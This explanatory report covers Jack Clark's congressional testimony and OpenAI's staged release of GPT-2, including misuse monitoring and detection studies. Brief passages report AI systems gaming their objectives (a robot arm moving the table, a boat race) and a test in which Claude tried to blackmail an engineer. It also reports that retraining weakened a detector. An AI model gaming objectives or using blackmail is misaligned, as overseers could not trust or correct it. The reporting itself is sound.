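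In *Import AI Newsletter 39*, Clark wrote that AI research needed enormous amounts of computing, money and expertise, and that this would "by default" benefit Amazon, Microsoft and Google. He hoped researchers might instead share their computers through a network and pay each other in cryptocurrency, and he described two projects trying to build one. By issue 136, he was dividing the field into "big compute" and "small compute" players. He named OpenAI as one of the few laboratories with huge resources, alongside DeepMind, Google Brain and Facebook's research group.

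GPT-3 later supported Clark's prediction. It needed what was arguably the largest computation ever used to train a machine-learning model, according to *GPT-3 AI language tool calls for cautious optimism* (2020). Others expected this too, as his quotation from de Freitas shows, but Clark told a wide audience about it years before GPT-3.

Clark was wrong about how soon machines would write well. In issue 16 (14 November 2016), he discussed the investor Keith Rabois's prediction that AI would soon write articles and screenplays that nobody could tell from human work. Rabois was offering to bet $1,000 on it, and Clark suggested that AI researchers take the bet. He thought such writing was unlikely "in the short or medium-term" because a program would first need to connect words with knowledge of the things they describe, which researchers call grounding.

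Just over two years later, GPT-2 was writing coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. By September 2020, according to *GPT-3 AI language tool calls for cautious optimism*, GPT-3's writing was at times indistinguishable from a person's. A few convincing passages are easier to produce than a whole screenplay, so Rabois may still have been too optimistic about the timing. But Clark had misjudged what the technology needed to write convincingly. His mistake also counts against the suspicion that he exaggerated AI's abilities to promote his employer, since here he underestimated something OpenAI was about to build.

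## What did Jack Clark tell Congress in 2018 and 2019?

Clark testified to three House panels while he worked at OpenAI, once in April 2018 and twice in June 2019. Each time he asked the government to measure how fast AI was improving and how it was affecting people, because nobody had good figures. He asked for few binding rules and said little about AGI. Clark alone signed the written statements, but he often wrote "we" and presented OpenAI's work, so the statements mix his views with his employer's.

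### Norms and workers

The April 2018 hearing was the last of three on AI held by a subcommittee on information technology. The subcommittee's members wanted to know what part the government should play, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Game Changers* (2018). Clark was still OpenAI's communications director.

In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) first asked for ethical norms, meaning shared expectations among developers about responsible work. Deepfakes had appeared the year before, mostly in pornography, and he warned that people could use the same technique on politicians. He thought the usual legal controls did not fit software that spreads freely, runs on ordinary computers and is written by people all over the world. He wanted developers to examine their own work as an attacker would before releasing it, as he and his co-authors had tried to do in a report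 on malicious use two months earlier.

Clark cited research on bias as evidence that norms work. When researchers showed that a system treated some groups worse than others, he said, its operators had usually made real changes without a law requiring it. He thought norms could later become templates for law and might also help the country avoid "reactive regulation". He asked for more conversation between researchers and officials, and offered to help run a workshop in Washington on misuse.

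Clark's second request was for more support for the AI workforce. Universities could not keep up with demand. In 2011, 474 people applied for an AI doctorate at Berkeley and 13 got in. By 2018 there were 2,229 applicants for 46 places. He asked for more funded doctoral places, including for foreign students, and for money to retrain workers and help universities start companies.

He also showed how uncertain AI's effect on jobs was. For 2020, the World Economic Forum expected AI to destroy 7 million jobs and create 2 million, while the research firm Gartner expected it to destroy 1.8 million and create 2.3 million. The forecasts ranged from a net loss of 5 million jobs to a net gain of half a million, too wide a gap for a legislator to plan a retraining budget.

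### A weather service for AI

Clark's third request was for measurement, based on his work for Stanford's AI Index, which collects figures from many sources, such as job advertisements and the results of standard tests. In one test, a program suggests five labels for each photograph and is scored on how often one of them is right. Clark (2019) told the House Science Committee in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* that this figure rose from 72% in 2010 to more than 97% in 2017. Because every program is tested on the same photographs, the results show a rate of progress, but Clark wrote that they correlate only loosely with performance on other tasks.

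The Index also depends on what other people choose to publish. In 2018 Clark listed four things that he and his colleagues could not find out:

- how fast self-driving cars were improving, because their makers kept the figures secret;
- how one robot compared with another, because there were no standard environments for testing them;
- where governments and companies were using AI, either nationally or state by state;
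- whether AI was ready for fields such as healthcare, because few people were coordinating any tests.

Clark suggested that the government run more public competitions. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had held races for driverless cars in 2004 and 2005 that helped make the technology viable, and in 2016 it ran a contest for automated cybersecurity. According to Route Fifty, a news site for state and local officials, Clark told the subcommittee that every agency had problems it could turn into a contest. He proposed contests in robot manufacturing, drone navigation and the safety of AI systems. Competitions encourage research and also produce measurements, since all the entrants attempt the same task and the judges record the results.

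Clark also wanted one agency to take the lead in measuring AI, and suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which already developed technical standards. He also suggested reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress from 1972 to 1995 and written more than 700 reports. He told members that, however well-meaning he and the other witnesses were, Congress would get the most accurate view by learning about the subject for itself.

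Clark said it was not yet clear whether AI would help attackers or defenders more, and that regular public measurement would provide "a kind of early warning system", according to FedScoop's *Experts advise lawmakers on how to overcome AI's ethical challenges*. A year later he compared such measurement to a publicly funded weather forecast.

Darrell Issa, a Republican from California, asked whether the United States should put export controls on AI, as it had on satellites and nuclear technology. FedScoop reported that Clark thought this would be futile because AI ran on consumer hardware and used mathematics that 17-year-olds learn in every country. He was right about the basic methods, but he had been writing in his newsletter since 2016 that only a few organisations could afford the largest experiments. Those experiments needed expensive machines, which a government can control much more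 easily than mathematics taught in schools.

### AGI in an attachment

In Clark's 2018 testimony, the term AGI appears only in OpenAI's Charter, which he attached at the end as an example of a public commitment. In his own text, he did not discuss OpenAI's aim of building AGI or the Charter's concern that developers might race to finish it without time for safety precautions.

Clark wrote about safety mainly as a matter of reliability. He said AI systems made mistakes that seemed "alien" to the people who built them, which could cause accidents or rule the systems out for uses that need firm guarantees. In the body of his testimony, he also wrote that criminals could misuse AI, but he did not mention that OpenAI was trying to build AGI.

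The subcommittee had asked about bias, ethics, privacy, transparency and global competition, and Clark answered those questions. He did not explain in his text why he mentioned AGI only in the attachment. The text shows that he could argue for measurement without referring to AGI, since legislators had enough reasons to want better figures on deepfakes and jobs.

Clark sometimes avoided the term AGI, but he used it in the first paragraph about OpenAI in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019), for the House Intelligence Committee. He wrote that a country able to deal with AI-made fakes would be better prepared for "other, future AI capabilities". This directly connected present and future risks, since governments would learn to handle powerful systems by practising on weaker ones, much as Amodei hoped safety researchers would.

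### Faked media

The Intelligence Committee met on 13 June 2019, soon after millions of people had watched a doctored video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. Someone had made it with ordinary editing tools, but members expected AI to produce much better fakes before the 2020 election. Clark told them that the problem would get worse and that no technical remedy would be enough alone. He said people would have to distrust digital media unless a reliable source could vouch for it. He used OpenAI's GPT-2 as an example of a system that could write misleading text, and described the company's decision to release it in stages.

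In his statement, Clark asked how good the best fakes were and how well existing tools could detect them, and answered, "We don't know!" He told the hearing that officials could have been tracking progress because researchers had published their methods openly for years (House Intelligence Committee, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"*, 2019).

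Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland, proposed changing Section 230 of a 1996 act, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, even if the sites do nothing about abuse. She wanted to protect only sites that took reasonable steps to moderate their content. Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, asked the other witnesses whether the law should treat social media companies as publishers. Clark doubted that it should, because people would quickly set up new sites to get around the rules, and he found it "very difficult to contemplate controlling speech in this way". He preferred authenticating content and holding users responsible for some of what they posted.

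Citron had just explained that she was not proposing to treat the companies as publishers, so Clark was objecting to a stricter rule than hers. When Welch asked who would be liable if a fake video ruined a company's share sale, Clark deferred to "the lawyer". Citron replied that the person who made the video would be liable.

Clark's written statement went further than his spoken answers. He suspected that "large-scale regulation" would become necessary as the technology improved, but thought giving people better information should come first. AI usually advanced faster than governments could respond, and he argued that officials had to know about a capability before they could respond to it quickly.

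### "Good enough" for whom?

Two weeks later, Clark told the Science Committee that AI had become "good enough" for companies to use widely, and that people should ask whom it was good enough for and at what tasks. He divided AI failures into two kinds. In the first, developers gather the wrong data or test too little, as when IBM's Watson recommended unsafe cancer treatments. In the second, the learning algorithm itself goes wrong, often because people have given it the wrong objective. As examples of the second kind, he described the boat race and a simulated robot arm that was supposed to slide a puck across a table but moved the table instead.

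He thought failures of the first kind were doing more harm in 2019, but that the second could become important in the long term. The computing power used to train the largest systems had grown 300,000-fold in six years, and he expected technical weaknesses to "scale up" with it unless researchers found better algorithms and governance improved. This was the closest he came to explaining to a committee why a fault in a video game might matter outside the game. He also asked for tools to detect "incorrigible behaviors", without explaining that safety researchers call a system incorrigible if it resists correction.

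Clark proposed that NIST maintain a "bias test suite", a collection of datasets for checking whether a product works equally well for different people. Another witness, Joy Buolamwini of MIT, had tested an Amazon product that analysed faces and found no errors for white men but a 31% error rate for women of colour, according to the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). On a test with 90 white men and 10 women of colour, such a product would make only about three mistakes, so the overall error rate would hide the problem. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which groups to count separately.

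Members of Congress brought up the more distant dangers themselves. Don Beyer, a Democrat from Virginia, asked what he called "the Skynet question", after the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Clark replied that AI systems would become more capable and people would give them more autonomy. He said the responsible course was to build institutions now that could cope with "really powerful AI systems", and that measuring today's systems was a way to start.

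Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, compared humans to Neanderthals about to meet a more intelligent species. He asked how much research was going into preventing AI from becoming self-aware and ambitious. Clark answered that OpenAI's safety team worked on the problem of systems that achieve their objective in a harmful way, and on teaching systems human values. Sherman was not satisfied and said he did not want "a really nice new form of intelligence" to replace him. He wanted a tool that did not try to affect the world.

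Clark and Sherman were talking about different dangers. In Clark's account, a machine without ambition could still do serious harm if it had a badly chosen objective and enough ability to pursue it. He did not say this plainly, and Sherman moved on to another question. Buolamwini thought that worrying about conscious machines distracted people from "dumb AI", such as pedestrian-detection software that misses children more often than adults. Beyer replied that good leaders should also look at the long term. So at least some members were willing to discuss advanced AI, and the committee had already examined AGI at a hearing in the previous Congress.

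### Would measurement put off regulation?

Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, wanted Congress to act immediately. She asked for laws requiring companies and public bodies to assess a system's effects before using it, and to tell consumers when AI helped make decisions about them. She also wanted companies to waive trade secrecy where it blocked oversight, and whistleblowers to have stronger protection. She told the House Science Committee that companies had published many ethical principles, but that she knew of none a public authority could enforce.

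Roger Marshall, a Republican from Kansas, asked how to get developers to build in safety when users might not notice the benefit. Clark suggested competitions, perhaps for the least biased system, along with ethics teaching and a change in developers' norms. Whittaker added that companies that profit from AI systems should be liable for the harm they cause.

Her answer points to a serious weakness in Clark's programme. A company can support norms and measurement without giving anything up, and it can go on selling its products while officials collect data. Clark had recommended norms in 2018 partly to avoid hurried regulation. A hurricane forecast saves lives because people can leave and officials can order them to. Clark asked for measurement, but he never said what result should lead Congress to pass a law or who should have the power to act on the findings.

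Some of the measurement Clark wanted would also have required forcing companies to share data. The first gap on his 2018 list existed because car makers kept their data secret. A government competition would not have made them publish it, though Whittaker's proposal on trade secrecy might have. In 2019 Clark asked for more openness about the AI that federal agencies buy, but this would have left most private uses hidden.

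Clark was open to regulation. He supported the kind of impact assessment that Whittaker wanted, and he called his own suggestions "necessary but not sufficient". He and Hadfield later proposed that governments license private regulators. A detailed law passed in April 2018 would have come before GPT-2 and might have focused on the wrong systems, which was a good reason to go slowly. But Whittaker's proposals did not require Congress to predict the technology, since a company can be liable for harm whatever kind of program caused it.

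In a footnote about his own interests, Clark wrote that he could be blunt because OpenAI sold no commercial products, so regulation could not hurt its business. This was true in June 2019, but OpenAI had begun taking outside investment three months earlier, and it started selling access to its models in 2020.

### What became of the proposal

Clark continued to argue for government measurement after he left OpenAI. In August 2021, when he was at Anthropic, he and Jess Whittlestone, a Cambridge researcher, published *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They argued that ordinary policymaking could not keep up with AI, and that governments should build permanent systems to track what it could do and how people used it. Their main argument now included the larger danger, because they wanted these systems to detect "strategically transformative capabilities" as well as harmful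 products.

NIST gradually took on much of the role Clark had suggested. Congress told it to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which it published in January 2023. That November the Biden administration announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Clark cannot take sole credit for this, because the first Trump administration had told NIST to plan technical standards for AI before he testified in June 2019.

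Clark's language to Congress had changed by 2025. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) told a House committee on competition with China that the United States could win the race to build "powerful AI" but also had to "get safety right". He had made part of this argument in 2019, when he warned that the country that led in AI would partly decide the values that others lived under, but in 2025 powerful systems were his main subject. Members asked about Anthropic's experiments, including a test scenario in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer, according to thezvi in *Congress Asks Better Questions*.

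The arrangements became less voluntary in 2026. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. That month the Commerce Department used export controls, which Clark had called futile in 2018, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare described the result as a de facto licensing system.

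Clark wanted public testing partly so that Americans would know what AI systems were good at, what they were bad at and "who they're failing". In early November 2026, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

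## Why did OpenAI hold back GPT-2 in 2019?

In June 2019, Clark told Congress that OpenAI was releasing its language model GPT-2 in stages. The staged release tested an idea that he and Dario Amodei had helped put forward in 2018. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) asked whether AI researchers should sometimes delay publishing their work, or not publish it at all, because others might use it to do harm.

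### The report on malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) grew out of a workshop held at Oxford in February 2017. Its 26 authors came mostly from universities. Only two of them, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic, and both were at OpenAI at the time. The authors are listed in order of contribution, with Clark third and Amodei last, so the report is better evidence of Clark's views than of Amodei's. It covers only deliberate harm from technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, and leaves out accidents and races between developers.

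Brundage and colleagues divided the threats into three areas:

- Digital security: a criminal can send one crude email to a million people or write a convincing one to a single victim. AI could remove this trade-off by writing a million convincing emails. It could also imitate voices and find flaws in software.
- Physical security: attackers could use AI to direct drones, including swarms too large for people to steer, or could make self-driving cars crash.
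- Political security: governments could use AI to sort through surveillance data, and propagandists could use it to fake videos or aim messages at the people most likely to believe them.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, and that researchers consider misuse when choosing what to work on. It also recommended borrowing methods from fields with more experience of handling research that can be misused, and bringing more kinds of people into the discussion.

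Brundage and colleagues used computer security as their main model. People who find a flaw in important software usually keep it secret until the software's makers have had a chance to fix it. Brundage and colleagues suggested that AI researchers might assess the risks before publishing, share some results only with trusted organisations, or let customers use a system without giving them a copy. They did not say which results deserved such treatment. The comparison is also imperfect, because a software flaw can stop being dangerous once it is fixed, but no similar fix can stop people from believing convincing lies. Brundage and colleagues predicted that protecting people from manipulation would be harder than protecting computers from attack.

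Brundage and colleagues also made points that critics of OpenAI could later have quoted. They doubted that limiting the spread of code could fully prevent misuse. They wrote that nobody should use fears of misuse to justify secrecy actually motivated by competition, and that anyone who withheld research should publicly explain why.

### What OpenAI announced

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. OpenAI trained it on the text of eight million web pages, which it found through links that Reddit users had rated well. GPT-2 was a directly scaled-up version of an earlier model, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and training data.

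Given the opening of a story, GPT-2 could write another page or more. In the best-known example, the researchers wrote two sentences about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The model added a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, a plausible name and employer for the setting, but it also gave the unicorns four horns. OpenAI said the model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects and did worse on technical ones. It also sometimes described fires burning under water. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the model scored 63%. The previous record was 59%, and people score more than 95%.

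On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and code for generating text with it. It withheld the full model, the training code and the collection of web pages. It named four ways in which people might misuse such systems:

- writing misleading news articles;
- impersonating people online;
- automating abusive or fake posts on social media;
- automating spam and phishing, which is the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money.

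OpenAI called the decision "an experiment" and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". But it thought AI researchers would eventually have to decide when to hold work back, as biologists and security researchers already did. It also quoted its April 2018 Charter, in which it had predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

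Seven people signed the post: Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Clark, Brundage and Sutskever. Three of them, the Amodeis and Clark, later co-founded Anthropic.

### How the staff reached the decision

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, gives the fullest account of the discussions inside OpenAI, using pseudonyms for the staff. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that colleagues had played with the model throughout 2018 and wondered whether they had built "deep fakes for text". Some people urged them not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. That winter the same staff member generated fake news about Brexit while sitting in an airport, and was startled by how good the model had become.

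OpenAI had motives besides fear of misuse. The senior staff member called the decision partly "a symbolic thing". Progress was fast, the staff member argued, and researchers needed to start changing their publishing habits while the stakes were low, or they would not be ready in five years, when those habits would matter much more. OpenAI also wanted to influence how people discussed the technology before Google published. In January 2019 Google researchers had described a related system and listed writing realistic, long articles among its exciting uses, and OpenAI's staff expected Google to publish in the normal way.

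OpenAI's post states the first two motives but does not mention Google. Shevlane interviewed the staff between 2019 and 2021, after they had already had to defend the decision many times, so they may have remembered their reasoning as tidier than it was. But wanting to get ahead of Google is not a very flattering motive, which makes that part of their account more believable.

### Who said "too dangerous to release"?

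The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from press coverage of GPT-2, not from OpenAI's announcement. On the day of the announcement, The Guardian ran a headline that the system "may be too dangerous to release, say creators", which Slashdot reproduced in *New AI Fake Text Generator May Be Too Dangerous To Release*. Wired called it "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", according to the notes for the Practical AI podcast episode *OpenAI's new "dangerous" GPT-2 language model*. The next day, Nieman Lab put the phrase in quotation marks, as if someone at OpenAI had said it, in the title of *A new AI fake-news generator may be "too dangerous to release"* (2019). TechCrunch followed on 17 February, according to Bailey's *OpenAI Built a Text Generator So Good, It's Considered too Dangerous to Release*.

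Other journalists were more careful. Lee (2019) quoted only the word "malicious" in the title of a BBC article, *Researchers create 'malicious' writing AI*, and OpenAI had used that word. In MIT Technology Review, Knight (2019) described a risk without judging the model in *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news*. But a Ghanaian politics blog reposted Knight's article the next day with "too dangerous to release" in the heading.

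The press reported OpenAI's doubt as certainty. OpenAI had said that it might be wrong and that it was worried about large language models in general. Readers of the headlines would have thought OpenAI had examined one program and found it unfit for release.

### Nine months of releases

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It first described a "staged release" in a May update signed by eight people, including Clark and Askell. OpenAI planned to publish the four versions of GPT-2 from smallest to largest, pausing after each one to study the effects. Its first parameter counts were slightly too low, and it had corrected them by August.

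| Release in 2019 | Parameters as first published | Corrected figure | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 117 million | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 345 million | 355 million | 23% |
| 20 August | 762 million | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1.558 billion | 100% |

In May OpenAI also published about 250,000 writing samples from each version so that others could build programs to detect machine-written text. Four outside groups studied the larger versions. According to OpenAI's August update, Cornell was testing how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and the Middlebury Institute was looking at possible uses by extremists. The University of Oregon was measuring bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was working on detection.

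OpenAI's last step was to publish the full model, alongside *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), a report by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, including Clark and Askell. The report gave several reasons for the release, including the model's useful applications and the small amount of misuse found. It also acknowledged that withholding the model no longer offered much protection, because determined people could by then build a copy.

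### Was it a publicity stunt?

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, published the day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported that academics who studied language were mostly hostile. They said GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be holding it back to generate hype. Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, agreed that the method was not new, but said everyone he had spoken to outside the field was amazed by the results.

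Some of OpenAI's choices encouraged the suspicion. OpenAI let journalists try the model before most researchers could, which several researchers resented. The announcement ended with an invitation to apply for jobs. A month later, OpenAI set up a company to raise money from outside investors.

Clark, Askell and Brundage explained the decision in *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview published in March 2019. They had recorded it on the day of the announcement, so they were responding to criticism they expected, most of which they had not yet seen. Clark compared OpenAI to a company that knows its lawn mower sometimes drips oil and opens its publicity with "we've made a slightly leaky mower". He thought journalists believed that AI's faults got too little coverage, and he hoped that talking to them openly about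 one would lead to a better discussion.

Askell stressed honesty, arguing that if OpenAI told people what it was withholding and why, they could follow its reasoning even if they disagreed. Brundage pointed out that laboratories had often kept models and code to themselves. He said OpenAI was unusual because it gave the risk of misuse as its reason and invited debate. In 2018, he and his co-authors had said that anyone who withholds research should explain why, and OpenAI had done so.

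These are good answers to a charge of deceit, but they don't refute the charge of seeking attention, because Clark wanted attention for the risks. His comparison also overlooks that GPT-2 was risky because it wrote well. A mower's maker loses by admitting a leak, since the leak makes the mower worse, but OpenAI advertised its model's ability whenever it warned about the danger. Shevlane observes that a laboratory can hardly describe its work as a new risk without also seeming to claim credit for a breakthrough.

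### Did secrecy keep out the people who could help?

Rowan Zellers, a researcher at the University of Washington, thought that withholding the model was more dangerous than publishing it. He told Shevlane that if researchers could not study the largest models, they would be unable to respond when propagandists built their own. OpenAI had offered his group only a restricted demonstration of a smaller version. In about two months the group built Grover, a similar model that specialised in fake news, and used it to make a program that detects such writing. The group held back the largest version of Grover at first, but gave it to researchers who asked by email.

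Howard also worried that small organisations would not be able to afford a copy of GPT-2, while a foreign government planning to disrupt an election easily could. He wanted the likely victims to have the same tools so they could defend themselves.

Another member of OpenAI's policy team told Shevlane that AI researchers could help with detection but had no idea how somebody might use a language model to topple a government. For that, OpenAI needed disinformation experts. This is a fair point about who should study the risks, but it doesn't explain why so few people of either kind got access. The policy also backfired. Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get it from OpenAI, so they built a copy and published it.

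### How hard was it to copy?

Howard estimated the cost of a copy of GPT-2 from public information. OpenAI had trained the earlier GPT for a month on eight graphics processors. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed it would need 80 processors for a month. Amazon rented out eight-processor servers for about $5,300 a month each, so ten would cost roughly $50,000. He doubled that to $100,000 to allow for mistakes. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy about $20,000 of equipment.

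OpenAI had conceded in its announcement that other researchers could reproduce its results. It hoped to limit how many did so at first, and to give everyone time to discuss what to do. Howard expected a delay of at least a couple of months and thought the extra time was worth having, because he did not want AI researchers to release powerful tools without warning. But he could not decide whether OpenAI should publish the model, because both choices seemed likely to do harm.

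The plan depended on people outside OpenAI also holding back. In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had copied the full model and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. He had done the work in about 200 hours, using some $43,000 of computing that Google gave him free, and had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. Clark called him and explained how propagandists might use such a model, citing Russia's campaign during its annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the danger more seriously after the call but still meant to publish.

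A researcher at MIRI then changed Leahy's mind. He argued that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that developers of much more dangerous systems would one day need to be able to take their time, and Leahy could help make that normal. This was OpenAI's symbolic motive, and it persuaded Leahy after the motive OpenAI had emphasised in public had not. He kept his model private, and it turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2.

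Gokaslan and Cohen were not persuaded and published their copy in August, writing in the title that readers could do the same. In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model that was easier to steer. Other companies cooperated. Hugging Face and the Israeli company AI21 Labs followed OpenAI's timetable, and the chip maker Nvidia published the code for a model five times the size of GPT-2 but not the model itself. Shevlane estimates that staged release delayed malicious users by four to seven months. That is a modest success for a policy meant to gain time, but it would have been a failure if the aim had been to keep such models from malicious users altogether. By 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024).

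### How much did OpenAI know about the danger?

OpenAI found it hardest to answer the criticism that it had not tested its fears. It had listed misuses it could imagine, but had not shown that a propagandist would find GPT-2 cheaper or more effective than hiring writers. Several researchers thought GPT-2's writing was too unreliable to be useful. AI21 Labs followed OpenAI's timetable out of respect, but said people were exaggerating the risk of fake news compared with the benefits of better writing tools.

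In April 2019, two months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, a member of its policy team alarmed a colleague by pointing out that they had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions about the larger versions. That November, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had been "unsure about how to best characterize such risks" at the time of the announcement.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Brundage argued from general features of the technology, namely that GPT-2 could write much faster than any person and that a trained system is easy to copy. These features show that someone could misuse GPT-2 to produce a great deal of text, but not that anybody wanted to or that readers would believe it. They still support caution, because OpenAI could never take back the model after publishing it but could publish it later if it waited. When a developer knows so little, a short delay is the safer mistake,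 provided it uses the time to find out more.

OpenAI used the time to bring other people into the discussion. In early March, it held a dinner with the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and nonprofits. Guests played the review panel of an imaginary company and debated whether to publish a piece of research, as Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley describe in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (2019). According to Shevlane, the guests disagreed about whether real companies should check for malicious uses before publishing.

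### The argument over motives in 2025

Six years later OpenAI gave a new explanation. It wrote that if AGI were going to arrive in one sudden jump, developers could prepare only by treating existing systems with more caution than they seemed to need, and "this is the approach we took for GPT‑2". It now expected gradual progress, and preferred to release systems and learn from how people used them. Nolan reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (2025) that Brundage, who had left OpenAI in 2024, accused it of rewriting history. Brundage said nobody had based the decision on expecting a sudden jump, and that releasing GPT-2 in steps was an early example of the approach OpenAI now recommended.

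The 2019 interview supports him. On the day of the announcement he told 80,000 Hours that the evidence increasingly pointed to "a more sort of gradual world". OpenAI's version is partly true, since its staff saw GPT-2 partly as practice for more powerful systems, but people can also practise for dangers that arrive gradually. Brundage exaggerated a little too, because until May OpenAI had not announced any plan to release the larger versions.

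He objected to the new account mainly because he thought it set a standard under which OpenAI would keep releasing later models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Nobody had such evidence about GPT-2 in February 2019, so by that standard OpenAI would have published the full model at once.

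## Did the misuse feared from GPT-2 happen?

OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 throughout its nine-month staged release. It found people discussing misuse but almost nobody attempting it. Propagandists and spammers started using language models later, once the models were much better and easier to use. In 2024 Clark, by then at Anthropic, concluded that he and his colleagues had identified the right dangers but misjudged their timing and severity.

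### Who was OpenAI watching?

Most of the 2019 evidence is in the report that Solaiman and colleagues published alongside the full model that November. The 15 authors worked at OpenAI and four other organisations, including Cornell and the Middlebury Institute. Clark, listed third in order of contribution, is the only one who later co-founded Anthropic. They sorted the people who might misuse GPT-2 into three tiers:

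- people with little skill or money, who might have a political cause or just be curious;
- people who can program moderately well and might build a tool for posting spam;
- highly skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state-sponsored hackers.

To follow the first two tiers, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate movements. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, which OpenAI attributed to the news coverage, but the discussion had declined by mid-May. These users showed little understanding of machine learning. A few announced plans, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had written code to carry them out.

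The monitoring worked best on the people least able to do harm, because state-sponsored hackers are unlikely to discuss their plans on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues thought such groups were the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2, and knew that several governments had experimented with it. But they wrote that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting state-sponsored groups.

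It is also weak evidence about the full model, because OpenAI had published only the two smallest versions before late August. The forums might have been quiet because GPT-2 was harmless, or because the staged release had kept the more dangerous versions from people who would have misused them.

### How convincing was the writing?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested whether readers believed news stories written by GPT-2. In their first experiments, a person picked the best stories. OpenAI reported in August 2019 that 72% of one group of readers found such stories credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

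A propagandist producing thousands of stories would not have time to pick the best, so Kreps and McCain ran a second survey without hand-picking the stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all continuing the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray text such as advertisements. For each version, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

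The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, and OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the full model. But OpenAI had already published the 774-million version, which was significantly more convincing than the 355-million version, before the survey. The results could therefore inform only the decision to release the full model, which brought a smaller increase in score.

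Many readers noticed errors and excused them because the story seemed plausible, but one objected to a story in which the United States and North Korea had fought two long nuclear wars. No reader suggested in the comments that a machine had written the text, although the survey question was not about this. The survey also did not measure whether a story changed anyone's opinion, which is what a propagandist wants.

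To study extremist propaganda, researchers at the Middlebury Institute further trained four copies of GPT-2, one each on the writings of white supremacists, jihadist Islamists, anarchists and Marxist-Leninists. They had each copy complete the sentence "The greatest danger facing the world today is", and used the last sentence of each answer to prompt the next. The copies used the distinctive vocabulary of their sources, and a program could largely sort their output by ideology. The imitation sometimes failed. The copy trained on white supremacist writings once produced a call for the destruction of Christianity, apparently because one of the manifestos in its training data quotes such arguments to refute them.

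This experiment shows that an extremist group with some technical skill could have automated its propaganda, but not that any group wanted to or that the propaganda would have won recruits.

### Could software catch it?

OpenAI's best detector recognised the full model's writing about 95% of the time, which would not be enough for a large website. On a site with a million posts a day, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that is 95% accurate on both kinds would catch 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. About five in six flagged posts would be by people. With 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990. OpenAI had said in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

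The 95% figure also came from favourable conditions. The test passages were several hundred words long, and accuracy fell below roughly 90% for passages under 70 words, the length of many social media posts. An attacker could also retrain the model to make detection harder. When OpenAI trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its simpler detectors fell to 76%. Solaiman and colleagues therefore expected websites to rely more on other clues, such as how many accounts share an internet address or how quickly someone writes.

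The Middlebury researchers found that even a weak detector can help investigators. Grover, the University of Washington's fake-news model, missed most of their machine-generated extremist text but almost never flagged human writing. So if it flags even 1% or 2% of the posts from a group of accounts, investigators have good reason to suspect that the group is using a language model.

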